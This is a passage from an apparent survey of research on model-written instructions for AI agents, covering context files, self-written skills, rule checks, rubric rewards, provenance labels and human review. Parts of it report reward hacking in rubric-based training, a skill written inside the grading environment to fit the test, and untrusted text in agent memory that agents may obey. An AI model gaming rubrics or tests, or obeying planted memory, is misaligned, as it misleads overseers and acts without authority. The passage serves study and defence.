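The effect on cost is much clearer. Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the 138 tasks, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%. Costs rose because the agents followed the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. With a context file, they also ran more tests and searched and read more of the code. Most of the generated files contained project overviews, but these did not help agents find the relevant code sooner.

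Gloaguen and colleagues also tested parts of the generated files separately, which comes closer to testing single rules. When they removed the advice on testing, GPT-5.2's average cost per task fell from 47 to 37 cents across the 138 tasks, and its success rate hardly changed. In the main experiment, GPT-5.2 cost 57 cents per task with a generated file. At that rate, testing 100 rules separately, with one run of all 138 tasks for each rule, would cost almost $8,000.

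The researchers suspected that generated files mostly repeat a project's existing documentation. They generated the files, deleted the documentation and example code, and ran the 138 tasks again with every agent except Claude Code, which they left out because of its cost. Generated files now raised the success rate by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. Much of their content was apparently correct but useless to an agent that could read the same thing elsewhere. A rule's value therefore depends on what else the agent can find, and can change when someone rewrites or deletes the documentation.

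These results compare generated files with developers' files, so they don't show what human review adds to a generated rule. Nobody reviewed the generated files before the agents used them. The developers' files were different texts by people who knew the project, though some may have begun as generated drafts. A detector of AI writing rated the developers' files much less likely to be machine-written, but the researchers conclude only that people probably wrote or edited them. To measure the effect of review, someone would have to generate a file, have a developer correct it, and run agents with each version on the same tasks.

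The tests also covered only Python, which models know well, and measured only whether the code worked. A rule about naming conventions would not raise this score, even if every developer on the project wanted it. Gloaguen and colleagues still recommend such rules, and advise developers to limit context files to what agents need and can't find in the existing documentation.

A follow-up, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), compared loading the whole file with giving the agent a hint about where to look things up. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists both studies' results as "null or conflicting" and advises teams to measure the effect of their own context files.

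### Skills that models write for themselves

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Skills that experts had chosen for the tasks raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of agent and model.

With three of the combinations, the researchers also tried skills that the model wrote for itself. In one session, an agent studied the task and wrote skills for it, but was told not to solve it. In a second session, an agent attempted the task with only those skills.

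| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Expert-chosen skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three did worse with self-written skills than with no skills. *SoK* (2026) quotes a much smaller loss of 1.3 points, from an earlier version of the benchmark with 86 tasks.

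The records of individual attempts suggest that poor results can have several causes other than bad model-written instructions. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI attempts examined, the agent never opened the skills. In one Claude Code attempt, the agent spent the whole run writing the skill and never produced an answer.

Some of the skills were also wrong. One task was to calculate the mass of a scanned object. The self-written skill stated that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres and converted them, so the answer was off by a factor of about a thousand. The expert-chosen skill warned against this assumption. Ten days after the runs, however, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to also accept the millimetre reading. A defensible rule can therefore fail a test of results when the expected answer is open to dispute.

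The most striking success was also weak evidence. On a task about a web page whose contents jumped around, the agent always succeeded with the skill it had written itself and always failed with the expert-chosen one. But the model had written its skill inside the environment used for grading. The skill listed the faulty components and the page elements that the test would check, so it was specific to that task and would help little with other unstable pages.

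Skills probably help less in ordinary work than the gain from expert-chosen skills suggests. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and took the skills from the top quarter by quality. Even so, expert-chosen skills lowered the average success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, often by steering agents toward an elaborate method when a simple one would have worked. Very long skills added only 0.7 points, compared with about 20 for short and medium-length ones, but only five tasks had very long skills.

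Testing a skill's results can replace some human review. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, tested on 83 SkillsBench tasks, in which an agent tries out a skill, works out why attempts failed, and proposes up to four revisions. A second agent rejects revisions that change nothing of substance or that the working agent never opens, since any gain from those must be luck. Skills produced this way reached a success rate of 60.7%, compared with 45.5% with no skills, 42.9% with skills the model wrote without this process, and 56.4% with the human-curated skills from SkillsBench. As with context files, no condition had a person review what the model wrote.

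So model-written instructions can outperform human-curated ones if the system tests and revises them. But results varied widely around the average. In finance, the optimized skills reached 26.7%, below both the human-curated skills (37.8%) and no skills at all (28.9%), though there were only nine finance tasks. Each skill was also for a single task, so the results don't show how well it would work on others. The method also needs software that can score each attempt reliably, which a shop may not have for refunds. Tao and colleagues recommend reviewing optimized skills before use, because agents may run the scripts inside them without asking anyone.

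### Turning corrections into checks

A good rule has no effect if the agent doesn't follow it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this using corrections that one user had given coding agents over about two months, such as a complaint that an agent had left temporary files behind. They ran six models on 19 new tasks, where the same preferences applied 29 times. The models met 31.6% of the preferences without any rules, 55.0% with all the rules as text, and 70.1% when the system also checked the work against the rules.

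TellOnce (formerly Trace) turns such corrections into rules without human approval. It first checks whether a message contains a lasting preference. "Be detailed this time" applies only to the current task, but "from now on, be more detailed" should change a stored rule. The system then records the behaviour the user wants, where it applies and any exceptions, and compares them with the existing rules. It must base every update on the user's own words.

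Next, the system tries to compile the rule into a check that describes when the rule applies, what evidence to look at and what counts as a violation. Ordinary code can enforce some rules, such as a word limit. But a language model has to judge whether the agent followed a rule such as "keep the comments that explain why this workaround is needed", because the agent may reword a comment without losing its meaning.

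Before a check takes effect, the compiling model writes three to nine example cases and labels each as compliant, in violation or outside the rule. A separate model call labels the same cases without access to the first labels, and then the check runs on them. The system activates the check only if all three give the same answer for every case. After three failed revisions, the system turns a clear rule into advice and leaves an ambiguous one inactive.

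This validation is stricter than many human approval steps, but it can't detect a stored rule that misstates what the user meant, because it only tests whether the check matches that rule. For example, if the stored refund rule has lost its exception for premium customers, the compiler will write a case in which a premium customer needs approval, the second call will agree, and the check will pass.

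During later tasks, a failed check can block an action or send a finished answer back for revision. An earlier version of Trace enforced its rules by matching patterns in the agent's commands. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) points out that this method can't express a rule about what a program does, such as what a function should return when a value is missing.

For the main test, simulated users with fixed preferences corrected agents during a learning phase. The researchers then froze the rules and counted how often the agents violated a preference on new tasks. They used two collections of tasks, ClawArena and the travel-planning part of MemoryArena.

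| Tasks and model | No memory | Relevant rules as advice | Rules with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

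The last two columns use the same rules, so the difference between them comes from checking and enforcement. That difference is large on ClawArena and small on MemoryArena, where advice already worked well. Enforcing a misunderstood correction would not have earned credit, because the researchers scored the agents against the simulated user's actual preferences. Real users may be less consistent than simulated ones, and these tests did not follow users who repeatedly change their minds.

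Task scores hardly changed. On ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 77.4 without memory and 77.2 with TellOnce, although violations fell by almost two thirds. A team that kept only rules that raised the task score would have discarded the ones that reduced violations.

### A wrong rule does more harm when software enforces it

The same mechanism makes agents follow wrong rules more reliably. Suppose the shop's rule has lost its exception for premium customers. If the agent reads the rule as advice, and also has the policy and a record showing the customer's premium contract, it may notice the conflict and pay the refund. But if the rule runs as a check before every payment, it blocks all premium refunds above $500 that lack a manager's approval, even when the agent has correctly decided to pay.

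Enforcing a rule makes it easier to notice when the rule is too strict. Premium customers who suddenly have to wait will complain, and a record of blocked payments will show which rule is responsible. A rule that is too lenient produces no such record. If a misread correction raises the refund limit from $500 to $5,000, the check passes every refund between those amounts, and those passes may reassure anyone who looks at the log.

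TellOnce has some protection against bad checks. The user's current instructions take precedence over stored rules, and the agent can appeal a verdict by presenting evidence to a separate model. However, a successful appeal applies only to that piece of work. The stored rule does not change, so the same dispute can recur in the next task. A person should review rules that agents repeatedly appeal, because those appeals are evidence of a fault that neither the compiler nor the example cases revealed.

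A shop can try out a rule as advice first and log what a check would have blocked. After a few weeks, someone can read those cases, which takes less imagination than thinking up customers in advance. The log won't show cases that never came up, or payments that a loose rule wrongly let through.

### Rules that grade and train models

Some extracted rules never reach a working agent as text. They form a *rubric*, a list of criteria that an LLM judge uses to score another model's answers. In reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well, the rubric's score can serve as the reward:

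reward = total weight of the criteria the answer meets ÷ total weight of all criteria

Models can write these rubrics, so one model's criteria for a good answer can shape another model's behaviour. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared generated rubrics with human-written ones, using 1,147 pairs of answers with a known human preference. Judges picked the better answer in each pair. Those that wrote their own rubrics were right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper reports a 27% gap in accuracy between generated and human rubrics.

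The models were good at checking requirements the request stated, but often missed those it only implied. For example, a walking tour for elderly people should include rest breaks even if the request doesn't mention them.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose hard pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pairs. Two annotators also wrote each human rubric independently, and a senior reviewer merged their versions. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of human authorship and human review, so it can't show how much a reviewer would improve a generated rubric.

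A poor rubric can be worse than none. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a judge averaged 87.0 on three general benchmarks without a rubric and 78.5 with rubrics it wrote itself. The paper's method, which learns its rubrics, reached 87.2, so even good rubrics added almost nothing on these tests. The self-written criteria seem to have replaced an overall judgment that was already sound.

Other systems extract criteria from preference data, records of which of two answers someone preferred. *OpenRubrics* (2025) has a model compare the chosen answer with the rejected one and write a rubric from the differences. It keeps a rubric only if a judge using it picks the originally chosen answer. This small test of results removes rubrics that contradict the data, but it can't remove a criterion that fits the data for the wrong reason. For example, if customers preferred the replies that gave them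 money, "offers a refund" would pass the filter.

### How training exploits a flawed rubric

Training reinforces whichever of a model's many answers score well, so it can expose faults in a rubric that a few test cases would miss. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes one fault that comes from adding up points across criteria. Suppose the shop's rubric gives four points for getting a manager's approval and one point each for six smaller things, such as a polite greeting and a clear summary. A reply that does all six smaller things but skips the approval scores 6 out of 10, while a reply that gets the approval but does only one smaller thing scores 5. Training would favour the first reply, although each criterion is reasonable by itself. One remedy is to group criteria so that an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group.

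The judge can also be the source of error. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong judge applying the rubrics. Three leading models from different companies, not used in the training, checked the judges' verdicts. For criteria on which the weak judge had just begun to give the model credit, the share of that credit rejected by all three checking models rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

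About a third of the wrong credits came from two-part criteria where the judge accepted an answer that met only one part. The refund rule also has two parts, since it depends on both the amount and the contract. Splitting it into separate criteria would make each part easier to judge, but could bring back the problem of adding up points.

Even after training with the strong judge, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The researchers attribute this to gaps in the rubrics, which mostly rewarded the presence of certain content, so a model could score higher by saying more. Their evidence is correlational, but the explanation fits the wider pattern that training can make some kinds of bad answer more common when the rubric doesn't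 penalize them.

To catch such problems early, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests the model every 20 training steps on a kind of task held out of training, and scores it with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between the two scores suggests that the model is learning to score well with the training judge specifically. The method also drops a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model can't adapt to one fixed list.

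### Why training makes a bad rule harder to undo

If the shop finds a bad rule in a context file, it can delete the line, and the agent will not read the rule in the next session. Some damage may remain, such as wrongly refused refunds or notes based on them. If a model was trained on the rule, there is no line to delete, because training has adjusted many of the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and those numbers also encode everything else it has learned. Correcting the rubric afterwards changes how the next model is trained but does not change the current one.

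The developers can retrain from a copy saved before the training, but this costs money and discards whatever the model has correctly learned since. They can also train the current model further with a corrected rubric, but then they have to check whether the old behaviour is gone or just rarer. That is difficult when the effects differ from the rule that caused them. None of the rubrics studied by Mahmoud and colleagues included a criterion favouring less accurate answers, so a developer who looked only for the behaviour the rubric described would have missed the loss of accuracy.

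Developers may also notice a problem too late. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge scored highest after 200 training steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Developers could not have seen this decline in the training reward. They could have recovered the loss by restoring the copy from step 200, but only if they had saved it and knew to choose it.

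Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. The model writes answers while given the rubric, and the researchers compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. As the model learns the rubric, the two likelihoods move closer together. With the weak judge, this progress stalled or reversed partway through training. In all four main runs, the measure peaked within 100 steps of when the three checking models gave their best scores. Developers can use the measure to help decide when to stop training, but they can't use it to detect a criterion that was missing from the start.

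A rubric is much easier to correct before training, while it is still a short text that a person can read and edit. *RubricArmor* (2026) follows the same reasoning and automatically fixes faults in generated rubrics before any model learns from them.

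## Provenance and authorship labels

A team can correct a bad rule, but the same mistake may return unless the team also finds the cause. Suppose the shop's refund rule lacks the premium exception. The model may have misread the policy, an employee may have edited the rule, or the policy may have had no exception when the model read it. Provenance, the record of a rule's origin and history, helps the shop tell these cases apart. An authorship label such as "AI-generated" covers only a small part of that history.

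### Four facts about a rule

A useful record keeps four facts separate: the passage the rule came from, the person or model that wrote it, the person who approved it, and the person or group whose authority it carries. A record for the refund rule might look like this:

| Fact | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source passage | Refund policy, version of 2 March, section 4: "Refunds above $500 need a manager's approval unless the customer holds a premium contract." |
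| Writer | The extraction model, 3 March. No later edits. |
| Approval | Head of customer service, 4 March, after comparing the rule with the policy sentence and checking three example refunds. |
| Authority | Finance director, who owns the refund policy. Covers customer refunds only. |

A rule can have a source and a writer without having anyone's approval or authority. This happens when a model writes a rule from a log of fifty refunds and the system admits it automatically.

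The source entry should be exact enough for software to find the passage. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) identifies a passage in an agent's log by the event, the field within that event, and the passage's first and last characters. A model chose passages to support 2,000 test questions, and software accepted a quotation only if it matched exactly one place in the event. In a checked sample of 500 questions, the passages were correct for 96.0% and complete for 96.2%. A genuine quotation, such as "Refunds above $500 need a manager's approval", can therefore still leave something out. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) describes a memory system that requires every extracted claim to keep at least one source passage.

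How each entry got into the record also matters. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what software logs as an agent works, what a person or model infers afterwards, and what the agent reports about itself. They consider self-reports the weakest of the three, because a model can cite a passage it didn't use. In the refund record, software can log the date and the model's name. If the extraction model supplied the source passage, that entry is a self-report, so someone still has to check that the passage supports the rule.

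### Accuracy and authority

Suppose the shop's card-refund system breaks down for six weeks, and employees pay every refund by bank transfer. A model that reads the log could write the rule "Pay refunds by bank transfer." The log would contain many examples of the rule and no exceptions, so a reviewer who compared the two would find nothing wrong. But nobody decided that refunds must go by bank transfer, and employees will return to card refunds once the system works again.

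The coding team removing the MUI library was in the opposite situation. Its rule against MUI carried the team's authority even though much of the code still used MUI.

A statement's authority also depends on how it is used. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, give the example of a calendar tool that can establish that a time is free but not that the user wants to book it. They label stored information as authorised, attested or unendorsed. Authorised information can support a user's decision or a standing instruction. Attested information records what a trusted source stated but doesn't show what the user wants. An agent can keep unendorsed information as background but needs the user's approval before taking a protected action based on it.

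Many supporting examples don't give a rule authority or prove it correct. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that extracts lessons from an agent's past tasks, merges similar ones and records how many lessons support each merged lesson. One well-supported lesson was to keep requesting pages of a list until a page came back with fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the software returned five items per page by default, so the agent stopped after the first page and failed a task it had passed without the lesson.

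Jayaram and colleagues fixed the problem by rewriting the lesson by hand, so the agent now sets the limit itself and continues until a page is empty. They concluded that the count measures how often a lesson recurs, not whether it is right, and said they wouldn't run such a system unattended without some signal of correctness or age.

### How systems use origin

Claude Code uses a file's location to decide whether to ask the user about it. A CLAUDE.md file can import other files, and in a shared project someone else may have added the import. The first time Claude Code finds a project file that imports something from outside the working folder, it lists the imported files and asks the user to approve them. If the user declines, the imports stay off and Claude Code doesn't ask again.

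In ordinary sessions, Claude Code loads imports in the user's own configuration without asking, because Anthropic treats those files as the user's own writing. Desktop sessions of Cowork, a related Anthropic product, skip any such import that leads outside the session's folder.

The approval step gives users some protection from instructions that other people add to a project. But a file's location does not reliably show who wrote its contents. Claude may have written parts of a CLAUDE.md file, and one command copies in instructions from other coding agents, so a user's own configuration may contain text the user has never read. Users also approve files as a list, so they can approve them without opening any.

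Each auto memory note in Claude Code includes its type and the time of its last change. The time helps Claude and the user judge whether the note is still current, but neither field shows whether the user has read it.

The Rust project, which develops a programming language, sets stricter limits on model-written text. Under its *Agent instructions*, an agent may not write nontrivial public comments, user documentation or error messages. The policy still applies to model-written text after a person edits it, so revising a banned text doesn't make it acceptable. For permitted changes that will become part of the project, the user must name another person who has already agreed to review them. Contributors must also disclose how and why they used a model, and must write the disclosure themselves.

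The policy treats instruction files for agents differently. A model may write these files, but only to link to, summarise or cautiously apply documentation that already exists for people. The files can restrict agents more than the documentation does, but can't create duties for people or permit anything it forbids. If no such documentation exists, the agent must stop and ask the user to write it for people first.

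Under a policy like this, the shop's agent couldn't turn the temporary use of bank transfers into a rule. It would have to ask the shop to add the practice to its refund policy, and the refund policy's owner would probably notice the mistake. This approach works best for organisations that already write down how they work. A small shop that relies on unwritten habits would have a lot of writing to do before its agent could use any of them.

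CrewAI, a framework for building AI agents, has an optional setting that lets agents learn from human feedback. A person comments on a piece of work, and a model extracts general lessons from the work and the comment. The system stores these lessons under a source name, which defaults to "hitl" (human in the loop). If the person approves the work without comment, the system stores nothing. Before the person reviews new work, the model revises it using past lessons.

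In CrewAI's example, a reviewer asks for citations for factual claims and finds them already added to the next draft. This saves the reviewer from repeating the request, but nobody approves the lesson. Suppose a manager at the shop writes, "Give this customer the refund without a receipt," and the model stores "Don't ask for receipts." The manager will see later replies that don't ask for receipts, but may not realise that a stored lesson caused them. The lesson comes from human feedback, but the manager's authority covered one customer, and the manager never approved the general rule.

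### How records become misleading

Agents' memories grow quickly, so many systems use a model to condense them. Zhan and colleagues tested whether the condensed memories still record where a claim came from. They wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. In each pair, the user stated a claim in one history, while in the other the same claim came from a source that couldn't authorise its later use, such as a tool or the AI assistant's own suggestion. Each of seven models then turned the histories into memories using seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing memory systems.

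In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some memories gave a claim more authority than its source had. In the other combination, the model avoided this error only by leaving out every unauthorised claim. On average, models left out 74% of these claims. About two thirds of the claims they kept gained authority they shouldn't have had.

When the researchers required models only to keep the claim, the models gave it too much authority in 55.8% of cases. This fell to 9.9% when the instructions also required them to preserve who had made the claim, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it.

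Ordinary software can lose the same information. IBM's system rebuilt the record of each merged lesson from a fixed list of fields and discarded everything else without warning. The lost data included the number of supporting lessons and a tag for how the lesson was produced, which another team relied on. The system now checks that the total number of supporting lessons is the same before and after merging. The shop could apply a similar test to its rules and refuse any merge that loses a source passage.

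A single authorship label also loses detail when people and models work on the same text. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a code change that combines a person's outline, a model's code and tests, and a person's later repairs. The guide recommends labelling the smallest unit whose history the team's normal workflow will preserve. For extracted instructions, that unit would usually be one rule rather than a whole context file.

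An "approved" label may not show how carefully anyone checked the rule. The label may also remain after the text changes, for example if an employee changes $500 to $5,000 after the head of customer service has approved the rule. To prevent this, the shop can store the exact text that the reviewer approved and cancel the approval whenever the rule changes. It should also record what the reviewer compared the rule with, although that record depends on the reviewer's honesty.

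Anyone who can edit a record may also be able to forge it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found no reports of signed records or other protection that would reveal tampering in the descriptions of provenance and monitoring systems they surveyed. A signature can show that nobody has changed an entry since it was signed, but not that the entry is true.

Untrusted text can enter an agent's memory, and the agent may obey it later. The shop should therefore have separate software fill in the approval and authority entries from employees' verified accounts, not from statements in a rule about its own origin. GitHub Copilot uses a safeguard of this kind by limiting whose work can create project memories.

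### What labels do to human reviewers

An "AI-generated" label could make reviewers look harder for errors or just make them more suspicious of everything with the label. Suppose ten of the shop's 100 rules are wrong, and without the label reviewers reject four of the wrong rules and nine of the correct ones. If the label leads them to reject six wrong rules and the same number of correct ones, they have become better at finding errors. If it also leads them to reject 30 correct rules, they have mostly become more suspicious. A study that measures only trust can't distinguish these outcomes.

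In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found some evidence that people check code more carefully when they know a model wrote it. They asked 28 people, mostly students, to check and repair faulty code written by GitHub Copilot, and told half of them where it came from. Those who were told searched more and made better repairs, but had a higher mental workload. The others often didn't realise that a model had written the code.

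This evidence is limited because each group had only 14 people. The informed group also used Copilot more during the repairs, which could explain part of its better performance. Since everyone's task was to check and repair code, the study doesn't show that a label would make a reviewer who expects to approve everything more careful.

In a much larger experiment, reported in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants decided whether to accept a proposed code change that they were told came from either a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on how often they accepted wrong changes or rejected correct ones. They did accept more wrong changes when the code was complex, so simpler rules may help reviewers more than a label would.

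*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) also found that disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on reviewers' opinions. 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, with randomly varied statements about whether the author had used AI. The statements didn't detectably change the engineers' ratings of the code or its author, or the number of comments they wrote. The researchers didn't report how many of the planted bugs the comments identified, so the study doesn't show whether the statements changed the number of errors the engineers found.

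Some engineers may have missed the statement. Among reviews with written feedback at the end, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the author had supposedly used it, compared with 7 of 236 when the author had not. This shows that some engineers noticed the statement, but not how many did.

Nearly all the engineers used AI to write code, which may explain why they didn't hold it against others. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier study at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. Almost all of that penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. They also cite a study from before modern language models in which reviewers more often rejected code changes labelled as machine-made. Tang and colleagues describe a study in which automatic repair tools wrote all the code changes, but some were labelled as human-written. Reviewers scanned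 the code differently depending on the label.

A seniority label did influence the Microsoft engineers. They rated the same code as better, and its author as more competent, when the author was described as a principal engineer rather than a beginner. The differences were small, at 0.15 and 0.18 standard deviations. Still, the shop might want to hide an approver's job title from a second reviewer until that reviewer has reached a verdict.

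People report being more careful with AI-written code than these experiments suggest. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries. About 65% initially trusted code changes less when AI had written them, and 61% required more evidence before approving those changes. If they still had doubts, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. The survey relies on self-reports, so it can't show whether the extra caution catches more errors.

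Unclear ownership would lead 29.3% of respondents to pause a review when AI had written the change, compared with 14.6% when it had not. They wanted to know which person could explain and maintain the code. An "AI-generated" label doesn't provide that information, but a reviewer who saw an authority entry such as "Finance director" would know whom to ask.

Studies of ordinary text also suggest that labels change opinions more than behaviour. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an AI label made British adults consider text less accurate but had limited wider effects. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a flattering AI with 2,610 participants. Explicit warnings slightly reduced their trust in the AI but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. Telling them only that it was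 an AI didn't significantly change even their opinion of it.

None of these experiments tested people who review extracted rules. A model wrote every rule in the shop's review queue, so an "AI-generated" label would appear on all of them and couldn't help a reviewer choose which to examine. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also warns that people may stop noticing a label that appears on nearly everything. The source passage and the authority entry are more useful because they differ from rule to rule and give the reviewer something to check.

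### What labels do to models

AI reviewers can be more sensitive to authorship labels than people are. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) asked people and models to choose which passages best matched a literary style. When the researchers swapped the "human" and "AI" labels, people chose the AI-written passages 13.7 percentage points more often than they had with the true labels, and models chose them 34.3 points more often.

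The direction of the bias is hard to predict. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Claude gave a text about chess higher scores when its label named a rival company's model, while Gemini marked down an economics text attributed to its rivals. A company therefore can't assume that an LLM judge always favours its own model family, or correct every score by the same amount.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no effect of author identity on language models' reviews. Two open models reviewed three versions of each of 165 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference: one without author names, one with authors from prestigious universities and one with authors from invented minor institutions. One model's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 out of 10, and the other's were equally stable. Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers,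 and author identity didn't affect how many of them the models found.

These results don't contradict the literary experiment, because Alharbi varied the author's institution, not whether the author was human. The models also gave similar scores to almost every paper, including ones that human reviewers had clearly rejected, so there was little sign that they were judging quality. The models found only 12.1% of the planted errors. An instruction to cross-check numbers, figures and claims raised this to 22.2%, still poor, although both models are well behind today's best. For the shop's LLM judge, specific instructions about what to compare are likely to matter more than the author's identity, which the shop can leave out of the judge's input.

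The working model that follows the rules needs some information about authority, because it may have to choose between conflicting instructions. Many systems try to signal authority by where they place an instruction. Chat models receive the developer's instructions in a system prompt, separate from the user's messages, and developers usually intend the system prompt to take priority.

Not all models give more weight to instructions in the system prompt. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight open models on 41 pairs of conflicting instructions about matters such as language and format. Compared with having both instructions in the same place, putting one in the system prompt increased its weight by 19 to 45 percentage points in three models and reduced it by 15 to 29 points in three others. The models were fairly small, so the strongest current models may be more consistent.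 Claude Code sends the contents of CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt.

Stating which instruction takes priority may work better than citing an author's credentials. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), models barely deferred to another model described as having better credentials, and the 6% difference could have been due to chance. When the researchers stated whose judgement took precedence, the difference was 35%. However, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites earlier work in which models responded more to descriptions of authority and expertise than to formal priority markers. Given this disagreement, "The refund policy takes precedence over this rule" seems safer than "A senior manager wrote this rule."

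*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent has to decide both which instructions to follow and which factual claims to believe. Ranking instructions by priority doesn't settle the second question, so a model trained to put the shop's instructions above a customer's could still accept a false statement from an official-looking source.

Zhan and colleagues tested labels that state what a piece of information can authorise. They gave seven models a stored claim and a task that depended on it, such as updating a user's profile. The model was supposed to act if the claim came from the user, but not if it came from a source without that authority. The table shows the average results.

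| What the model received | Unauthorised actions | Authorised tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim without its origin | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The same, with a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with its origin described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim without its origin, but with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with both its origin and a correct authority label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

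The general warning made models more hesitant about both good and bad information, much as an "AI-generated" label might make a reviewer suspicious of every rule. The authority label prevented most of the unauthorised actions without reducing useful work. A description of the origin alone was much less effective, perhaps because the model still had to work out which actions that origin permitted.

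The researchers also tested a complete system that assigned the labels automatically. A model identified the message that supported each memory, and software labelled the memory by whether that message came from the user, the assistant or a tool. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 to none in 350 cases, and authorised task completions hardly changed, from 139 to 140. The labels couldn't help with information that the system had never stored, which is one reason so many authorised tasks still failed.

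The label has this benefit only if it reaches the model. Claude Code removes the header of a rule file before loading the rule, and removes certain comments from CLAUDE.md files. The shop can keep a full record for employees in the header or those comments without using up the model's input, but it would need to put the authority label in the rule's text for Claude to see it.

The shop would also need a different way of assigning authority. In the experiment, a user's statement could authorise a change to that user's profile. For the refund agent, the user is usually a customer, who can authorise a change of address but not a new refund limit. If the system gave every user's statement the same label, a customer who wrote "refunds under $5,000 don't need approval" could get the finance director's authority.

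## Deciding which rules a person must check

Some rules, such as the shop's refund limit, need a person's approval no matter how likely they are to be right, because the approval gives them their authority. For most other rules, a team has to decide whether a person's check is worth the time. It can approve every rule, admit rules automatically and correct the bad ones later, or send only selected rules to a person.

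Many systems come with this choice already made. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory, finds that most memory systems treat storage as a fixed part of extraction rather than as a decision that someone should control.

### Approving every rule

The main argument for having a person approve every rule is that no automatic test reliably picks out the safe ones. The evidence is strongest for rules drawn from agents' past work. In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) collected candidate rules from the logs of coding agents and had people judge 133 of them. An automatic policy had admitted 72, and a separate check had marked another 11 as verified. The reviewers rejected 114 of the 133, wanted further review of 19 and judged none safe to admit automatically. They rejected all 11 that had been marked as verified. The supposed verification was often routine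 output from testing software or an agent's commentary on its own debugging.

Qi and colleagues chose these candidates as a hard test and used a strict definition of "safe", so a random sample would probably do better. Still, in this test, passing an automatic check was very weak evidence that a candidate was safe.

AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* recommends that customers of its rule-extraction service read all the extracted rules before testing them, because finding a mistake then takes less time than tracing it from a failed test. Customers should look hardest at rules that the model inferred, rated low in confidence or couldn't link to any statement in the document. They should also look for rules that have lost their conditions. For example, the unconditional rule "the employee is eligible for parental leave" would make every employee eligible.

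Human review is valuable for rules that control payments, even if reviewers miss most errors, as the physicians who approved drafted replies did. A reviewer who catches a third of the wrong rules still prevents about a third of the harm. Volume is a harder problem, because a reviewer with a long queue has less attention for each rule. AWS keeps the task manageable by limiting each document to 50,000 characters and advising customers to start with a small part of their rules. This approach is practical for a shop with 30 refund rules but not for a company whose agents write thousands of notes a week.

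Approval also fails when nearly every candidate is bad. A reviewer who caught only a third of the 114 rejected candidates would have let 76 through. The team should then improve the extraction, or reject candidates by default, before asking anyone to read them.

### Admitting rules automatically and correcting them later

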